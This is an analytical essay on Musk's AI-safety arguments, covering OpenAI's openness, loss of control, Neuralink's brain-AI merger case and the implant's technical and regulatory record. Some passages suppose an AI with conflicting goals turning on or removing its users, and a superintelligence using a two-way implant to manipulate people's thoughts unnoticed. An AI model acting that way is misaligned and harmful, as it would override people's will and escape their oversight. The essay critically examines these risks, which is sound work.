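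Urban himself raised the objection that bad people are also trying to make wands and could use the discoveries OpenAI published. He called this "a serious concern", but then turned to the benefits of competition without saying why they would outweigh it. Publication is an odd answer to Musk's worry about theft, because a dictator would no longer need to steal the technology. The only protection would be that everyone else had it too.

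The amount of protection depends on whether defence is as easy as attack. Superman can stop another Superman by hitting him back, but many weapons can't be stopped by using the same weapon in return. If one group uses AI to manipulate markets, others can use AI to detect it and respond. If one group uses it to design a plague, everyone else has to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people while the disease spreads.

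The blogger Scott Alexander made a related criticism the month OpenAI launched. He argued that if an AI could go very quickly from roughly human ability to vast superiority, and if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help the least careful developer finish first. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, discussed this argument in a January 2016 email to Musk and the other founders. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits of AI but not necessarily the science. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024. Musk had therefore privately accepted an important limit on openness more than a year before Urban presented publishing everything as central to the plan.

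Alexander's criticism depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, many groups could stay close together, much as Urban imagined, but a lead of a few weeks might be decisive if an AI can rapidly improve itself. Muehlhauser thought a human-level AI would reach superintelligence mostly by improving itself, but noted that only a minority of experts expected this to happen very quickly. Even complete openness would leave the richest organisations well ahead, because publishing research does not give people the computers they need to use it.

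### Why spreading AI does less about loss of control

Spreading AI widely could prevent a monopoly, at least under favourable conditions, but it does much less to prevent a loss of control. Musk told Urban that if AI was linked to the will of a large number of people, the outcome would be one that a large number of people wanted. That link is missing when people lose control of an AI, no matter how many people have access to it.

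It may also make an accident more likely. Suppose each developer of a superintelligence has a 1% chance of losing control of it, independently of the others. With a hundred developers, the chance that at least one loses control is about 63%. The true figures are unknown, but adding developers increases the risk unless each new one makes the others safer.

Urban argued that having many AIs with different goals could instead make humans less likely to lose control of AI in general, presumably because the others could restrain one that went wrong. That might work if the systems were different enough. But developers who learn from the same published research may build systems with the same faults, and then they could all fail together, just as a single disaster could strike several planets.

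Muehlhauser's reply to Urban's AI posts gives another reason for doubt, although he wrote it seven months before OpenAI existed. He suspected that most designs for advanced AI could not be made reliably safe, whatever goals their makers gave them. He compared the problem to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert would have to start again with a system built for security, because Microsoft designed Windows to be cheap, flexible and easy to use. If he is right, publishing powerful designs first and working on safety later would probably spread designs that cannot be made reliably safe. Muehlhauser added in 2017 that his view was contentious and that some well-informed researchers were more optimistic.

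He also thought AI research was still fairly easy to monitor in 2015. A list of 500 researchers would probably include the 150 or so most talented, and others would notice if the best of them suddenly disappeared into a secret project. He expected monitoring to become harder as the number of serious projects grew, and in Urban's account OpenAI was trying to increase that number.

Sharing safety research could help keep AI systems under human control. A method for doing that would be worth giving to everyone, including competitors. OpenAI's founders intended to work on safety, and this part of their plan is easier to defend than publishing every advance in AI capabilities.

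Musk had already tried openness at Tesla, which made its patents available to other companies in 2014. He wanted competitors to move faster because more electric cars would mean less pollution, and another car company was no threat to anyone. With AI, he wanted some things to go slowly, and he told Urban that superintelligence should not arrive too far ahead of a way to connect it to human brains. A laboratory that gave its discoveries to everyone would tend to make superintelligence arrive sooner.

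In the interview with Altman, Musk agreed that spreading AI was not enough and that it had to be combined with a fast connection to the brain. If everyone who wanted such a connection could have one, he said, that would "solve the control problem as well". His main answer to loss of control was therefore the project that became Neuralink.

### Musk after OpenAI

When Musk spoke to Altman in 2016, he was spending about half a day most weeks at OpenAI, which had nearly 40 staff, and he said it was going well. He left its board in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following year and gradually published less about how its most powerful systems worked. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the mission he had funded. The 2016 email weakens his complaint about secrecy but has less bearing on his complaint about profit.

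Musk began warning about AI again in March 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He registered his own company, xAI, that same month. These actions are hard to reconcile except by the reasoning he had given Urban, that he would prefer people to stop but wants to take part as long as they don't.

With xAI, Musk offered a new theory of AI safety, saying that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would want to keep humans around because they make the world more interesting. Urban had unintentionally given a counterargument in 2017, when he described how humans treat other animals. People find many animals fascinating but have still caged them, experimented on them and destroyed their habitats.

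Musk did keep some of the openness he had wanted from OpenAI. In 2024 xAI released the full parameters of an early version of its chatbot, Grok, for anyone to use. But xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk controls. He now leads one of the few companies that might come to control advanced AI, though he told Altman in 2016 that it would be very dangerous for one company or a small group of people to do so.

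Musk still says that AI could be catastrophic. At a technology conference in March 2024, he put the chance that it would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. When xAI introduced a new version of Grok in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He had expressed a similar attitude nine years earlier, when he told Altman that he had given SpaceX less than a 10% chance of success and felt less afraid once he accepted those odds, though in that case he was mostly risking his own money.

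## The Neuralink post and the case for joining brains to AI

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-machine interfaces, which pass signals between the brain and a computer. On 28 March 2017 he announced on Twitter that a long piece about the company would appear on Wait But Why in about a week. He said it was hard to find the time, but "existential risk is too high not to". Urban's index page on Wait But Why still shows the tweet. The post, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, appeared about three weeks after the announcement.

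Urban's access in 2015 had led to this second invitation. He knew little about Neuralink except that it wanted to hasten a "whole-brain interface". He went to San Francisco and met half of the founding team, then met the others over the next few weeks and questioned Musk at length about the far future. Musk said he had met more than 1,000 people to choose this team, which included a chip designer from IBM and two researchers who had given up tenured posts. Urban also consulted outsiders, including his friend Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist, and the science fiction writer Ramez Naam.

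The post was the public's first full account of why Neuralink existed. *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy. Don't believe it* (Kirkpatrick, 2017), an item passed on from MIT Technology Review, credited the post with revealing the thinking behind the company. News agencies relied on it too. *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (Toh, 2017) reported Musk's plans from his interview with Urban. A blog called The Question Concerning Technology (2017) described Urban's thoughts on technology as "glib" and almost entirely uncritical. The lack of criticism mattered more because readers had no other detailed account to compare with the post.

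### Urban's formula for a Musk company

Urban thought all of Musk's companies followed one formula, which Musk worked through backwards, starting with a change that would improve humanity's chances of a good future. The change would come quickly only if the whole economy worked on it, which would happen only if there was money to be made. Often an industry was ready to take off but lacked one engineering breakthrough, which Urban called the match. Musk would found a company to make that breakthrough and sell something in the meantime to pay for the work. SpaceX, for example, launched other people's satellites while it developed cheaper rockets.

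Neuralink planned to make medical devices. Brain interfaces for paralysed people already existed in 2017, and Urban explained how they worked. Surgeons put about 100 electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When the patient tries to move an arm to the right, perhaps 38 of the electrodes detect a neuron firing. When the patient tries to move it left, 41 others might do so. A computer learns which pattern goes with which attempt and moves a cursor to match.

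The match, or what would start the industry, was less clear. Urban compared his questions about it to asking someone in 1760 what would set off the Industrial Revolution. He settled on two obstacles, which were recording far more neurons at once and implanting the device without opening the skull. Overcoming both would start an industry that would eventually produce the whole-brain interface, or "wizard hat", in which nearly every neuron could exchange signals with the outside world.

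The formula fits Neuralink less well than it fits Tesla. Each electric car that replaces a petrol car reduces oil use a little. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor helps that person, but it does nothing about AI. A thriving implant industry wouldn't either, unless joining brains to AI would make AI safer.

### The argument for merging

Musk described the interface as a third layer of the brain. The limbic system, which produces emotions and urges, is the first layer, and the cortex, which reasons and plans, is the second. He said that phones and computers already act as a third layer, so people are cyborgs already, but very slow ones who have to type with their thumbs. His argument for a faster connection, as Wait But Why presents it, has five steps:

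1. People are going to build superintelligence, whatever anyone says about the danger.
2. An AI that is separate from people and far more intelligent may have goals that conflict with theirs, and may turn on them.
3. Slow communication keeps the AI separate. If people take too long to talk to, Musk said, "the AI is just going to go by itself".
4. A whole-brain interface would increase bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a brain and a computer in a given time, by several orders of magnitude. The AI would then feel like part of the self, as the limbic system and the cortex do.
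5. Everyone who wanted such an AI could have one, so billions of people joined to AIs would decide the future together.

The last step applies the reasoning behind OpenAI to AI connected to people's brains. It depends on nearly everyone joining at about the same time. Urban expected the first healthy people with implants to be "pretty rich", as the first owners of mobile phones were. If an implant gives its owner a superintelligence, those early buyers would be the small group with a monopoly that Musk feared. The AI would also run in the cloud, so whoever owned the servers might have some power over what billions of people thought.

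Urban had trouble with the fourth step until one night he understood it to mean that the AI would be him. The next day he tried to explain this to a friend and confused them both. He wrote that he wavered between believing the idea and taking Musk's word for it, and was inclined to listen because Musk "knows how to colonize Mars". Nobody has colonised Mars, and knowing how to do it wouldn't make Musk right about the self.

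Urban did raise one good objection with Musk, that a computer would still think vastly faster than a brain even with a whole-brain interface. Musk agreed that the interface would not solve every problem, but said that more bandwidth would help and was "directionally correct", and asked why anyone would go in another direction. Urban did not pursue the question, but one answer is that researchers can also work on giving AI the right goals or on tools for inspecting how it reasons.

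### Faster connections and shared goals

The argument is weakest where it infers shared goals from high bandwidth. Communication can give an AI information about what a person wants, but it doesn't give the AI the same goals. The computers of two rival trading firms can exchange thousands of messages a second while each firm tries to take the other's money.

Musk supports this step by comparing it with the brain, where the cortex and the limbic system coexist. But besides a fast connection, those two parts share genes and a blood supply, and they die together, so neither could gain by getting rid of the other. An AI on distant servers shares none of these things with a brain. Even with those ties, the cortex and the limbic system conflict. Urban's own example is a craving for a ninth sweet, which comes from the limbic system and goes against the cortex's judgment.

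In this comparison, the AI corresponds to the cortex and the human to the limbic system. That could turn out well for the human, since much of what the cortex does serves the limbic system's drives. But Urban also looked forward to interfaces that would let people turn down their cravings, and by the same comparison an AI could turn down human desires instead of satisfying them.

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the fullest published criticism, the pseudonymous blogger niplav called Urban's post the most thorough case for brain interfaces as a safety measure, but couldn't find a clear explanation there or anywhere else of what merging with AI meant. Most versions seemed to amount to using a computer faster. A person at a keyboard can already correct an AI, examine its workings or rate its plans. If an implant lets them do this twice as fast, the advantage disappears once the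 AI also doubles its speed.

niplav also argued that an AI whose goals differ from its user's has a reason to remove the user, who might interfere. Merging would therefore help only if the AI already had acceptable goals, or wasn't the sort of system that pursues a goal to the utmost. Competition could squeeze the human out as well. Once AI is better than people at nearly everything, the human half slows the pair down, and a rival that uses AI alone will win.

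Some of niplav's points favour the implants. A person with a fast connection might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and catch a bad plan, or tell the AI much more about what people value. Humans with implants might also do the long-term planning and leave only short tasks to the AI. These uses are sensible, but they make the implant a tool for people working on AI safety, whereas Musk had offered it as the main safeguard. niplav, who claimed no expertise in neuroscience or AI safety, ended up valuing such research about one and a half times as highly as before, but still thought other approaches more promising.

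### A way into the brain

Urban himself raised the risk of hacking, in what he called the scariest paragraph of the post. He warned that criminals or terrorists who could send signals into a person's brain might change that person's vote or identity without the person ever knowing. He answered that a large "brain security" industry would grow up to stop them, and that new technology nearly always helps more people than it harms.

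He didn't return to this danger when he discussed AI, although Musk's plan would connect a superintelligence to the brain permanently. Kahn, Vanian and Khan (2022) wrote in *Elon Musk claims Neuralink's brain implants will 'save' memories like photos* that superintelligent machines could use a two-way implant to control humans just as easily as humans could use it to stay in charge. niplav added that people have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain has no comparable defence against signals sent straight to its neurons.

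This is a problem for Musk's fourth step, because he wanted the AI's ideas to feel like the user's own, and a person who can't tell the two apart can't detect manipulation. An implant that only recorded signals would avoid most of the danger, but it couldn't put the AI's answers into anyone's head. It would let people send input to the AI much faster without merging their brains with it.

### How fast people can express themselves

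Musk assumed that the brain works much faster than people can speak or type. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) questions this by distinguishing what an implant can record from what a person can choose, confirm and express. Jiang cites a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people process only about 10 bits per second of task-relevant information, whether they are typing, moving or remembering. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For typing, the count includes which key a person presses but not how hard they press it.

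If deciding what to say is the slow part, an implant can't speed people up much. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that typing through an advanced Neuralink might be about as fast as making a phone call. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so people may think faster than the measurements show, and Jiang treats how much faster as an open question.

Urban's post included a similar figure but did not draw the same conclusion. One of Cerf's graphs showed human thinking at 30 bits per second, and Urban used it to show how much is lost in speech and typing. But even an interface that transmitted all 30 bits per second would leave people far slower than a computer.

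In September 2026, Musk told Chinese state television that human output peaks at about 100 bits per second, while computers communicate at a trillion, according to *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 每经网. By those figures, computers are ten billion times faster than people. Urban's doubt from 2017 still applies, because an implant that made people a thousand times faster would leave computers ahead by a factor of ten million.

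### From 500 neurons to a million

Neuralink's team told Urban that an interface able to record a million neurons at once could change the world. The maximum in 2017 was about 500, from a couple of hundred electrodes. A million is 2,000 times that, or about 11 doublings. If the number of neurons recorded doubled every 18 months, as the number of transistors on a computer chip once did, it would reach a million in about 16 and a half years, around 2034.

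The actual trend was much slower. The researchers Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the largest number of neurons recorded at once, in any animal, had doubled every 7.4 years over about 50 years. At that rate, the 11 doublings needed for a million-neuron implant would take 81 years, until 2098, and Urban estimated that recording every neuron in a human brain would have to wait until 2225. Musk told Urban that he had passed over genetics because humans take twenty years to grow up and "we just don't have that amount of time", but on the historical trend the implant would take about four times as long.

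Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes, about five times the 2017 maximum, spread over 64 flexible threads. If each electrode detects as many neurons as in Urban's figures, the N1 can record roughly 2,500. The 7.4-year trend would have reached about 1,200 by late 2026, and the 18-month trend about 42,000. So Neuralink seems to be somewhat ahead of the old pace and far behind the one Urban hoped for. The comparison is rough because an electrode may detect several neurons or none, and other laboratories may have recorded more.

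Getting the signals out of the head is difficult too. The 2026 paper *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts the N1's raw signal at about 200 million bits per second and its wireless link at about one million. The link is this slow because a realistic implant can use about 10 milliwatts for communication, and its kind of radio needs about 10 nanojoules per bit. That allows a million bits per second, so the implant has to compress its signal to fit.

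At the same raw rate per electrode, a million electrodes would produce nearly 200 billion bits per second. Sending all of it by the same kind of radio would take around 2,000 watts, about as much as an electric kettle uses. Compression can shrink the signal by a factor of a hundred or more, and the paper calls for radios that use less than a thousandth of the energy per bit. A million electrodes are therefore not physically absurd, though they are a long way from the N1.

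Yet the N1's modest link already carries data at 10,000 times Musk's figure for peak human output. Software uses nearly all of that data to work out one intended movement. This fits Jiang's view that adding electrodes may make an implant more accurate and reliable without letting its user communicate much more.

### Neuralink's forecasts and its record

In 2017 Musk told Urban that Neuralink aimed to have a product for people with severe brain injuries on the market in about four years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not allow the company's first human study until May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down after an accident. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull on 28 January 2024 so that Neuralink's robot could sew the threads into his motor cortex.

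Arbaugh can now play chess and video games by thinking about where the cursor should go. In the weeks after the operation, some of the threads retracted from his brain, leaving him with fewer working electrodes, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*.

Three people had Neuralink implants by January 2025, and Musk planned 20 to 30 more that year (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) put the total at 21, slightly short of the low end of his target. Seven of the 21 had their operations in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

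By late November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30 people and had FDA permission for a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself. The product Musk planned to have in four years is therefore more than five years late.

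He also told Urban that people without disabilities might be able to use the technology in 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators and how well it worked for patients. That period ends in April 2027, and Neuralink is still studying people with serious medical conditions. The company plans to explore implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe, according to Contrary Research. Kahn and colleagues doubted that regulators would let healthy people take the risks of brain surgery. Naam had told Urban that it might take 50 years for people to start getting implants for reasons other than disability, and longer for most people to have them.

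Musk's safety argument works only if the interface is ready by about the time superintelligence arrives, whereas a medical device can arrive late and still help patients. Since 2017, AI has gone from winning at Go to chatbots and agents that people use in their daily work. Neuralink has removed the wire that used to stick out of patients' heads, but its implant still mainly reads intended movements. Joining a mind to an AI would also require sending detailed information into the brain. Flip Sabes, one of Neuralink's founders, told Urban that this is harder than recording because stimulating one neuron disturbs many others.

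Neuralink no longer emphasizes AI when it describes itself. In late 2025 its website gave its mission as restoring autonomy to people with medical needs now and unlocking "human potential" later. Austin Chamber's business directory entry, *Neuralink*, uses nearly the same wording, and neither statement mentions AI. The omission may not reflect a change in purpose, since Urban had warned his readers not to mistake a Musk company's business for its purpose, and a company seeking approval for a medical device has good reason to talk about medicine.

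In the September 2026 interview, Musk still said that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines. Without it, he said, an AI dealing with a person would be like a person talking to a tree. But he also said that communication would be too slow even if the AI were friendly and willing to serve people. This second claim is easier to defend than what he told Urban, because a willing AI could surely do more for people who could tell it more. It also assumes the AI's good will, which in 2017 the merger was supposed to secure.
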